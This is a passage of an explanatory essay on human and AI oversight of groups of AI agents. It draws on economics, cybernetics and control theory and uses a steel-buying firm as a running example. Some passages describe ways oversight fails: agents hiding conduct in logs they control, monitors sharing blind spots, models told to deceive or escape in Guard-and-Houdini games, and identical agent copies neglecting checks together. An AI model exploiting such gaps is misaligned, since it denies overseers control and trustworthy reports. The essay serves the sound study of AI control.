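A similar result covers deliberate concealment. If an agent controls one source of information, such as its own log, but can't influence the others, it can hide only what doesn't appear in any other source, provided the overseer compares them. A delivery record that the agent can't edit adds a source, but an explanation the agent writes in the same log doesn't.

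### Stopping without judging

All these overseers reach a verdict by reasoning. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that this keeps the regress going. A monitor that has to infer that its system is failing relies on the same abilities whose failure it is meant to detect. Checking the monitor takes a further inference, which needs its own monitor, and so on. On this view, the regress stops only at an interrupt that involves no inference and is outside the reasoning it halts. Sarma compares it to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove before thinking. An engineering example is the watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer if the software hangs.

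The advantage of this kind of interrupt is that faulty software can't override it. But a watchdog timer detects only that the software has stopped responding. During the steel scramble, all 12 agents would respond on time while they bid against each other, so the timer would never go off. A better interrupt for the firm would freeze all steel purchases once the day's orders passed 500 tonnes. Somebody would have to choose that figure, test the switch and decide when buying could resume, and the questions about authority, evidence and competence would apply to those choices. But the firm could answer most of those questions in advance instead of during each scramble.

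Sarma's first step is also too strong. A monitor that runs on separate equipment and reads separate data need not share the system's fault, even if it reaches its verdict by reasoning. Stopping a system also doesn't always undo the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. For example, a steel contract signed by an agent still binds the firm after the agent has stopped.

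### How much each extra overseer catches

If no overseer is perfect, the practical question is how much another one adds. Suppose *k* overseers check the same conduct, and harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Let *c* be the share of harmful acts in a blind spot common to them all, and let *m* be the chance that any one of them, independently of the rest, misses an act outside it. The total miss rate is then

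c + (1 − c)m^k

Suppose all overseers share a blind spot covering 5 percent of harmful acts, and each independently misses 20 percent of the rest. One overseer then misses 24 percent of harmful acts, two miss 8.8 percent and three miss 5.8 percent. A fourth lowers the rate only to 5.2 percent, and no number of overseers can bring it below 5. Halving the blind spot would help more than adding a fourth overseer, since three overseers would then miss 3.3 percent.

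These inputs are invented, but real models do share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine at once disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000. Kohli calculates that the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The models mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and people disagree about many of these items, so the 5.1 percent figure doesn't measure how often today's models would miss real harm.

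Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of its members. However, agreement among judges can create too much confidence in their verdict. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements cuts the random noise to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator, but leaves almost all of the bias, because the 12 reduce it only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

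Choosing overseers from different developers seems a natural way to shrink the blind spot, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it barely helped. They give the rate at which two overseers accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the overseers' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. More accurate overseers made a larger difference. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers cut shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, entirely because the readings were more accurate.

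The formula also suggests that a 5 percent blind spot is somewhat optimistic. If two overseers each miss 24 percent of harmful acts and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, both miss the same act 10.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent under the 5 percent blind spot. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors.

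Small miss rates also add up over time, as *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out about a monitor that covers 99 percent of the ways a system can act. With the three overseers above, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of ten independent harmful acts gets through. More overseers also raise more false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a one percent false-alarm rate produces 10,000 alarms for every million harmless actions. Three independent overseers, each with that rate, would stop about 30 sound contracts a day at the purchasing firm, and someone would have to review them all.

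### Chains of AI overseers

When overseers check the same conduct side by side, only one needs to succeed, but when they vouch for one another in a chain, they all do. Each overseer added to a chain is therefore another way for it to fail. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI depend on such chains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, recursive reward modelling, in which AI evaluators supervise each other in a hierarchy with human judgement at the top.

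Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain might work. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. From the results, they gave each model separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

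1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then worked out how the ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The table gives their estimates for a system whose general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the best number of steps for each game.

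| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the system at the end of the chain gets stronger.

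Adding steps can help, but only up to a point. In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. By their formula, direct oversight succeeds 15 percent of the time. One intermediate overseer raises this to 18 percent because each step is much easier. A second lowers it to 16 percent because the easier steps no longer make up for having one more that can fail. If the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, a chain appears to be no better than a single step.

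Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. If neighbouring models share blind spots, an overseer may miss a flaw in its successor that the successor also misses in the next model, and the true rates could be lower. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and most were much weaker than current models, so the percentages are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real chain would fail.

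## Can agents that check one another do without an outside controller?

A chain of overseers ends with someone whom nobody checks. Arranging the overseers in a circle avoids this. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Every guard is watched, so three people do a job that had seemed to need an infinite number. If such a circle works, the purchasing firm could let its 50 agents check one another without involving the manager.

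Hurwicz wrote only a few lines about the circle of guards, and his account assumes that watching a guard makes that guard truthful. He didn't say what would make the watching work. Economists who study firms had already worked on that problem for decades, and political theorists had encountered a version of it in governments.

### When checking pays

A guard who looks away saves effort or earns a bribe. Suppose looking away is worth 3 to the guard and the penalty if caught is 10. The guard does better to check if the probability of being caught times the penalty is greater than the gain from looking away, which here means a probability above 0.3. At 0.1, for example, the expected penalty is only 1, so the guard does better to look away.

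In a circle, a guard's chance of being caught for neglect depends on whether the next guard checks. Suppose a guard who checks will notice neglect 40 percent of the time. If all three check, each would face an expected penalty of 4 for neglect, which is enough to keep it checking. But if guard 3 stops, guard 2 no longer risks a penalty and stops too, and then so does guard 1. Guard 1 was watching guard 3, so guard 3 now risks no penalty either. The circle can settle into either honest checking or general neglect, and in general neglect no guard gains by checking again alone. Honest checking lasts only if each guard expects the next one to check more than 75 percent of the time (0.3 divided by 0.4).

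Game theorists call both patterns Nash equilibria, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Some economists regard such equilibria as self-enforcing. Hurwicz disagreed, because that argument covers only the moves the rules allow. A guard might also forge the logbook, and if that benefits the guard more than checking, honest checking needs further enforcement.

Even with detection at 0.1, a penalty above 30 makes checking worthwhile, but a bigger penalty also raises the bribe a guilty guard will pay for silence. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analysed a chain in which each monitor can sell silence to the person they have caught. A monitor will report honestly only if the reward for doing so is at least as large as the penalty the culprit would face. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent accusations. Because the next monitor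 will not always detect a false accusation, the penalty for making one must be larger than the reward, and the next monitor's reward must then match that larger penalty. If every monitor investigates honestly and catches 80 percent of false accusations, the penalty has to grow by a quarter at each step, so a penalty of 10 rises to about 93 after ten steps.

Strulovici proves that if rewards have an upper limit, detection is imperfect and monitors care only about their own payoffs, no equilibrium free of such deals contains any honest investigation. The proof covers only open chains, but Strulovici suspects that circles are vulnerable too, partly because each monitor has some indirect control over whoever monitors them. Also, if the amounts must rise at every step, they cannot return to their starting level when the circle closes.

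Chains of collusion do occur. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended it with a sting operation, probably because doing so would help their careers and protect them from blame. Hurwicz also thought that some people, whom he called intervenors, have the power to discipline guards and principles that rule out corruption. Strulovici likewise concludes that enforcement depends on ethical behaviour. Selfish guards who check one another have no obvious way to produce such behaviour.

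### Paying the monitor

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz tried to end the regress with a financial incentive. Their example is two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. No one can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man lifted, so either can slack at the other's expense. Their solution was a specialised monitor who keeps whatever income is left after paying the workers. Better monitoring increases that income, so the monitor has a reason to do the job well without being monitored.

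This works less well when the monitor's reports determine the workers' wages. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010, published 2012) points out that a monitor who pays the workers out of the remaining income can gain by reporting that they did too little.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the outsider a different job. Suppose four workers can each add 100 to a team's output by making an effort that costs them 60. All four should work. But if they share the output equally, each gets back only 25 of the 100 they add, so nobody does. No other way of dividing the output solves this. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is worker *i*'s share of output *x*, and the workers divide everything among themselves, then

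Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*) = *x*

For each worker to gain the full value of their effort, every share would have to rise by 1 whenever output rose by 1, but the shares can only rise by 1 in total.

Holmstrom's solution does not always pay out everything the team makes. If output reaches 400, each worker gets 100; if it falls short, they all get nothing. A worker who slacks now saves 60 but loses 100, so each works as long as the others do. An outsider has to take the money when the team misses the target, because otherwise the workers would be left with, say, 300 and good reason to share it. The outsider doesn't need to watch anyone. At the purchasing firm, the equivalent would be to mark down all 12 steel-buying agents whenever the total steel bill was too high, without working out which of them caused it.

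The outsider in this scheme may need watching too. If one worker slacks, the outsider collects 300 and the worker loses only the 40 that remained after the cost of effort. The outsider could secretly pay the worker 41 to slack, leaving both better off at the expense of the other three. The scheme also needs a measure of output that everyone can trust, and often the only measure is the monitor's report.

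Rahman deals with that case. Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. She is too busy to check his work. A fixed wage gives him no reason to count, and a bonus for finding a mismatch gives him a reason to invent one. Ann does the following instead:

1. On some nights, she secretly takes money from the till.
2. Bob reports whether the till matches the bills.
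3. If Ann took money, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch.
4. If she took nothing, she pays him only if he reports no mismatch.

Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count. The cost of getting him to do so depends on how he is paid. Suppose counting takes effort worth 1 to Bob, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If Bob gets the same wage for every correct answer, he can say "no mismatch" every night and be right 90 percent of the time, so the wage must exceed 10 before counting is worthwhile. Rahman gives a cheaper formula in another example, where Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. Applied to the till, it pays 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about 1.11 for correctly reporting none. Either guess then earns an average of 1, while counting earns an average of 2, or 1 after subtracting Bob's effort. Slightly higher payments therefore make him count,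 at about a fifth of the cost of the equal wage.

Organisations already use tests like this. Rahman mentions that American airport security adds images of bombs to inspectors' screens, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, includes images whose quality is already known. The tests fail if the monitor learns the answer from someone else. Friday knows when he has been secretly told to slack, and if he tells Robinson, neither has to make an effort.

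Ann is outside because she knows something that Bob has to discover, but Rahman shows that a group can do without someone in her role. Friday can decide at random whether to work and later report which he did, and the contract can pay Robinson only if their reports agree. The two of them can write this contract themselves, provided they can destroy money or pass it to someone else when the reports disagree. With a second worker, Rahman finds payments that always add up to zero, so no money has to leave the group, but then somebody must again issue secret instructions. In both versions, the group still depends on something it does not fully control, either a way to dispose of money or a source of secret instructions.

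### Authority without a last judge

None of these schemes explains who has the right to impose a penalty. Hobbes thought that someone must have final authority, but many later political thinkers have tried to do without such a person.

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato had misdirected political philosophy by asking who should rule. The question assumes that whoever rules will have largely unchecked power. Popper wanted to ask instead how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, and he valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. Hurwicz's lecture describes such a mechanism. Police guard the citizens, elected supervisors guard the police, and citizens can vote the supervisors out. This is also a circle, but a sturdier one than the three guards, because citizens suffer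 when the police are corrupt and so have a reason to act. It still has limits, and Hurwicz gives the prohibition of alcohol in the United States as a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) how authority can have a foundation without a supreme person. A local by-law may be valid because a minister's order authorised it, and the order may be valid under a statute. The statute is valid because Parliament enacted it, and British officials treat what Parliament enacts as law. Hart called the standard that these officials apply a rule of recognition. It is a shared practice among officials, and no higher law makes it valid. Asking whether it is valid would be like asking whether the metre bar in Paris was correct when it was the test of every measurement in metres.

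Hart's account offers a way to end the regress of authority without Hobbes's sovereign. If the purchasing agents all treated a contract as frozen once two of them had objected to it, the objections would have authority among them. But a shared practice can serve any purpose. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work alone invented a veto command and identity badges for their group. Such a practice also does not end the regress of evidence, since agents can agree about who decides and still all be wrong about whether the steel arrived.

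Elinor Ostrom documented groups that governed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that people shared, some for centuries. In the systems that lasted, the monitors were often the users themselves or people answerable to them. Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and two colleagues rejected Hobbes's emphasis on an external enforcer and stressed enforcement within the group.

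Agents can check one another with little extra effort, as farmers do when they take turns drawing irrigation water. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open a little longer, but the next farmer is already waiting beside it and loses water if the first one cheats. If this raises the probability of detection to 0.9, a penalty of only about 3.4 is enough to deter cheating that gains 3. Ostrom found that lasting commons usually began with mild penalties and raised them for serious or repeated offences.

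The purchasing firm could copy part of this. An agent that has to buy steel cheaply does worse when another agent bids up the price, so if it can see the others' orders, it has something like the waiting farmer's reason to object. It has no such reason when another agent overpays for paint.

### Copies, fines and reputations

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, doubt that agents yet have what keeps such human groups in order. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety captains turn back, some because they don't want to hurt the whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten return with a catch, and next time fewer may turn back. Bariach and Law argue that agents will soon face similar choices with no equivalent of a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. They call a population of agents an unruly swarm if its interactions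 produce behaviour that nobody could predict by making each agent safe on its own.

Mutual checking needs someone who can penalize violations as well as someone who notices them. The captains who turned back could see the other ten boats through their binoculars, but if nothing happens to those boats, the expected penalty is still zero.

Several proposals would give machine agents an outside controller. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a published set of rules, a program that watches for violations, and a controller that imposes sanctions, all separate from the agents' own reasoning. A public record lists each agent's current status and past violations, which gives agents something like a reputation. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that people can't safely assume artificial agents have absorbed any values,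 so the rules must work through consequences alone. If the sanction is larger than the most any agent could gain by deviating, compliance becomes a Nash equilibrium. When only some violations are detected, the expected sanction must exceed that gain.

A fine of 10 points deters a machine agent only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid losing points. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one can't learn from a fine, though whoever trains or configures it can. Deterrence is therefore an uncertain basis for a system of agents that check one another, but some ways of enforcing a rule don't depend on it. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who drives out through the wrong exit. The software equivalent is a payment system that refuses any order above an agent's limit. It works whether or not fines deter the agent, but only against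 actions that somebody anticipated.

Copies of the same model raise a different problem, because penalties deter choices but do not prevent honest mistakes. If all 50 agents run on a model that misreads a certain clause in steel contracts, the agent that checks a contract will make the same mistake as the agent that signs it. The probability of detecting the mistake is close to zero, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that. Copies with the same instructions are also likely to make the same decision about whether to ignore faults, so they could all neglect their checks without exchanging a message or a bribe.

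In other ways, machines may be easier than people to put in a circle. A program doesn't get bored, and it has no use for a bribe unless someone has built it to seek money. The gain from looking away might be close to zero instead of 3, although an agent trained to finish quickly may still skip checks. The firm can also hide whose work a checker is reading and change the pairings every hour, which would be hard with human guards who know each other.

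Rahman's secret tests are useful even when pay isn't involved, because they measure how often the checkers succeed. Suppose the manager plants 50 overpriced contracts among the real ones and the agents catch 20. The best estimate of the detection probability is 0.4, but with so few contracts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.54, a range that includes the break-even point of 0.3 from the guards' example. If she plants 200 and the agents catch 80, the range narrows to between about 0.33 and 0.47, which is above that point. The planted contracts have to resemble the real ones, and someone has to know which they are and keep it from the agents. The manager, or a program under her control, would then be outside the circle in the sense of having information that the agents lack.

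### Who writes the rules?

Some writers also want the rules to be made inside the system. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that oversight of interacting language models should be built into the system's structure, because external supervision assumes more stability than such systems have. It proposes networks of models that interpret, enforce and revise their own norms. The rules and sanctions in *Institutional AI* are also part of the wider software system, but the agents' reasoning does not maintain them.

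The practical case for internal governance is speed. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a blog post for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a messaging platform that sent two million notices a second across 47 markets. Each new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. Chandel wanted the system to enforce policy on itself as it ran. A reader objected that this was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and the software would carry them out, with anything complex or high-stakes going to a human expert. That answers much of the objection, but it puts people outside the system back in charge of the rules.

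Even if the agents in the steel scramble had checked one another perfectly, they would have confirmed that all 12 had followed their instructions, and the firm would still have bid against itself. Checking could have stopped the scramble only if the agents had a rule about the group's purchases, such as a limit on simultaneous bidders. Somebody would have had to write that rule, or else give the agents permission to write it and a standard for judging it.

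Ostrom's fishers and farmers often wrote their own rules, and agents might manage this too. But fishers who set the catch too high ran out of fish themselves, whereas if purchasing agents agree on a rule that makes their work easier but raises the price of steel, the firm pays. The case for giving people the last word over the rules therefore rests on whose interests the system is meant to serve, and it would hold even if the agents checked one another perfectly. It requires an outsider with authority over the rules, who need not take part in the daily checking. Ostrom found that even these self-governing groups were more likely to last when governments at least recognised their right to make rules.

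This is harder when the agents belong to different firms, because the purchasing manager can't write rules for her suppliers' agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. A circle that spans several firms will fail that test unless the firms or a government give someone that authority.

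## How much must an outside human see, know and be able to change?

The right to rewrite the rules is of little use to a manager who can't tell what her agents are doing, or who finds out too late to act. Researchers in cybernetics, economics and robotics have tried to work out how many different responses a manager needs, what she must know, and how quickly she must be able to act on that knowledge.

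### Enough responses

Ashby derived his law of requisite variety from a game. One player, D for disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, R for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. R can get the same outcome for at most three rows, by using a different column for each. On a fourth row R has to reuse a column, which gives a different outcome. With nine disturbances and three responses, R therefore can't reduce the number of outcomes below three without more columns.

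If one measures variety in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Here H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance, H(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and H(E) is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. The formula assumes that if the controller always responded the same way, all the uncertainty in the disturbance would carry through to the outcome. It also describes the best case, in which the disturbance alone determines the response. A controller who can't see the disturbance, or who responds partly at random, does worse.

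The system itself often absorbs some of the disturbance. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell stops most blows, with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. He accounted for this passive absorption by subtracting another term, K, so that H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R).

Suppose each of the firm's 50 agents can be in four states that matter to the manager, such as waiting, bargaining, committed and in dispute. If the agents are independent and the states equally likely, each agent contributes 2 bits, for a total of 100. A manager with eight responses can remove at most 3 bits, so at least 97 bits of uncertainty remain. That figure applies only if every combination of the agents' states is a different outcome that she must prevent. If she only has to decide whether total spending is within its limit, one bit is enough. The other 99 bits don't affect that decision, so they count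 towards K. A single response, such as freezing further orders, deals with overspending, though she can't tell from one bit which agent to correct.

The total also falls if the agents are not independent. If the 12 that buy steel always move together, they contribute 2 bits between them instead of 24, and the firm's total drops from 100 to 78. Such emergent behaviour makes a group easier to control, provided the manager can see the pattern and has a response aimed at steel buying.

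Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is only a "limited tautology", and that designers who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook good ways of controlling a system. Ashby had conceded part of this, writing that the law doesn't depend on experiment because it is about how one can arrange entries in a table. The manager can't use the law to determine whether each agent has four relevant states or 40, and her answer largely determines the result. The law does rule out fine control of many independent things by someone with only a few responses.

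Ashby applied it to Hitler, whose control over Germany, he wrote, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". But a dictator has officials who pass reports up and carry orders down, and Stafford Beer built his theory of management on arrangements like these. His two remedies for a manager with too little variety were to filter what comes up and amplify what goes down. At the purchasing firm, a filter might list only the materials that more than three agents are bidding for, which would reduce thousands of messages to a line or two. To amplify, the manager could issue one rule limiting the number of bidders, and all 50 agents would change their behaviour.

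*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns this into a test that an auditor could apply. The variety of the human overseers, multiplied by the gain from amplification, must at least equal the agents' peak variety. A manager with 3 bits of variety overseeing agents with 100 bits needs a gain of about 33. But giving 50 agents copies of a rule adds no information to the rule. It works because each agent applies it to circumstances the manager never sees, so the agents supply most of the variety. The gain therefore depends on the agents following the rule, which is one of the things the manager has to check.

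Filters also discard information before anyone knows whether it matters. Beer pointed out that the average temperature of all the patients in a hospital would not reveal that one of them had a fever. He therefore wanted a separate alarm channel that takes severe signals straight to the top of an organisation. The firm could, for instance, send any complaint from a supplier directly to the manager. It would probably have to build its own filter for steel, since Telukunta and colleagues found that none of 22 tools for running agents fully covered the behaviour of groups. They graded the tools against their own framework using public information, so the count is rough.

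### Telling one situation from another

A filter is useful only if the manager can work out from its output what she needs to know. Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows how it works can calculate its complete state from its outputs over a period. Rudolf Kalman formulated the idea mathematically around 1960.

Suppose two agents each hold a stock of steel and the manager sees only the total. The first agent's stock doubles every day and the second's stays the same. If the total is 30 tonnes today and 40 tomorrow, she can work out that the first agent began with 10 tonnes and the second with 20. But if neither stock changes, the total is 30 tonnes every day, and she can't find out how much each agent holds, however long she watches.

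In general, let *x* be a list of *n* unknown quantities that change by the rule *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), and let the report be *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*), where *A* and *C* are tables of numbers. The system is observable exactly when the rows of

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

include *n* that are independent of one another. With one stock doubling, the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 1), which give two separate equations for two unknowns. With both constant, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1), which amount to one equation.

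The manager can do this calculation only if she knows how the stocks change. Agents built on language models follow no rule as simple as doubling, and they may change their approach halfway through the day. But she doesn't need complete observability, because under the test that Li and colleagues set, her report only has to differ between cases that require different verdicts. The number of agents bidding for steel would be enough to catch the steel scramble, without the 12 separate stock levels.

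It also matters how early in the chain of events the manager looks. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. Nerves in the skin can start the same response earlier, by detecting cold air before the blood has cooled. A controller that reacts only to errors can never eliminate them entirely. If the manager watches the prices her agents have paid, she can react only after an error. If she sees the orders they are about to place, she can act before the firm bids against itself.

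Controllability, the counterpart of observability, means that the available inputs can bring the system to any desired state. The manager doesn't need that much control, but she needs a separate way to act on each kind of problem she has to correct. If she can only set one spending limit for all 50 agents, she can't restrain the steel buyers without also restraining the agent that buys paint.

### How much of a model?

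Conant and Ashby's title states that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Taken literally, that would require the manager to have something like a working replica of her 50 agents in her head. Their proof, known as the good regulator theorem, establishes much less:

1. The state of the system and the action of the regulator together determine an outcome.
2. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.
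3. Suppose that a best regulator, in one and the same state, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
4. It could then lower the entropy by more often taking the action with the commoner outcome. For example, two outcomes that occur 60 and 40 percent of the time have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and at 70 and 30 percent the figure is 0.88.
5. That contradicts the assumption that it was already the best, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
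6. It loses nothing by choosing one of those actions and always taking it. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each state.

Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pairing of states with actions as a model. They acknowledged that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but called these unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objected that a regulator that merely copied the system's state would qualify as a model. He also pointed out that the proof requires the regulator to have perfect information about that state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly argues that the theorem shows only that the regulator acts without randomness, which is poor evidence that it has a model of anything. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the premises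 are also very unlikely to hold in real settings. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since it would be zero if the firm overpaid for steel by exactly 20 percent every day.

Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. Its information must arrive in at least two batches, and it must keep as little of the first as those decisions allow. The second batch must determine which of many problems it faces, and these must be varied enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system could change which decision is best. What it keeps is then equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the system. A manager is in roughly this situation if they read a report in the morning, can't remember all of it and don't know what will go wrong in the afternoon.

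Others have changed different parts of the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to be partly random. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent able to pursue a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model that can predict its environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call a regulator good if, from suitable starting conditions, it permanently keeps things within an acceptable range, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove, for systems that move in discrete steps without randomness, that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are as much a part of the observer's interpretation as of the regulator.

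Some control therefore requires hardly any understanding. A payment system that refuses orders above a limit regulates spending well without any information about steel. The manager needs little more if she only enforces a total. If she might also have to deal with a bankrupt supplier, a bidding scramble or an agent that keeps reopening the same dispute, she needs a picture of the system detailed enough to support a different decision in each case. The repaired theorems make it likely that the understanding she needs grows with the range of problems she has to handle, but they don't prove this for people because they are about ideal regulators.

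### Rules and commands

The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that any central authority could have enough of this knowledge to direct an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge that matters is about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. These circumstances change constantly, and the people on the spot know them. A central authority instead receives statistics, which lump together goods that differ in quality and location. Prices let people coordinate without collecting all the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, and few of them need to know why.

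Hayek later argued in *Rules and Order* (1973) that an outsider can improve an order of this kind by revising the general rules that its members follow. Detailed commands usually make it worse, because they stop people from acting on knowledge that only they have. On this view, the purchasing manager shouldn't tell an agent to buy 40 tonnes from a certain mill on Tuesday, because the agent may have learned that the mill will charge less on Wednesday, when it has a lorry to fill. But she doesn't need to know anything about mills or lorries to limit how many agents bid for steel at once.

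Beer's filters make Hayek's problem worse because they remove details that a manager needs to give good commands. But Hayek's case is weaker for software agents. A trader may be unable to put what he knows into words, while an agent can send the manager its whole record in a second, though she lacks the time to read it. Another program could read it for her and issue detailed commands, but that program might share the agents' blind spots.

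The steel scramble is also awkward for Hayek's faith in prices. The agents treated a price rise they had caused themselves as news about the market. In Hayek's example, users of tin respond to a higher price by using less, but these agents responded by buying early. They had good local knowledge but followed a bad rule, and Hayek thought an outsider could improve rules. In some cases, though, the manager should give a direct command. If she hears by telephone that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, she has the decisive fact and the agents don't.

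### Acting in time

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually be able to understand every part of any machine they built, but he worried that this could take longer than the machine needed to finish its task. He mentioned checkers programs that could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

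The owner could have stopped the factory at any time, but he didn't know he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. Wiener concluded that human understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance. This requirement is too strict for dangers people can foresee, because a switch that stopped production when the warehouse was full would have saved the owner even if he understood nothing at the time. It is more convincing for dangers nobody has foreseen.

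If the manager at the purchasing firm gets a report every hour, takes 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and needs ten minutes to pause the right agents, a scramble can run for 90 minutes before she stops it. She can cut short a scramble that would otherwise last four hours, but not one that is over in ten minutes.

Ashby treated speed as part of variety, since a controller can't regulate more than it can communicate. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's total. Even with perfect intelligence he couldn't fully counter the enemy's moves, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

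Researchers who study people supervising robots have a simpler measure, called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), gave an early account of it. As *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* explains, the calculation uses two times. Unattended time is how long someone can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Attention time is how long it takes to bring the performance back up. Then

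agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1

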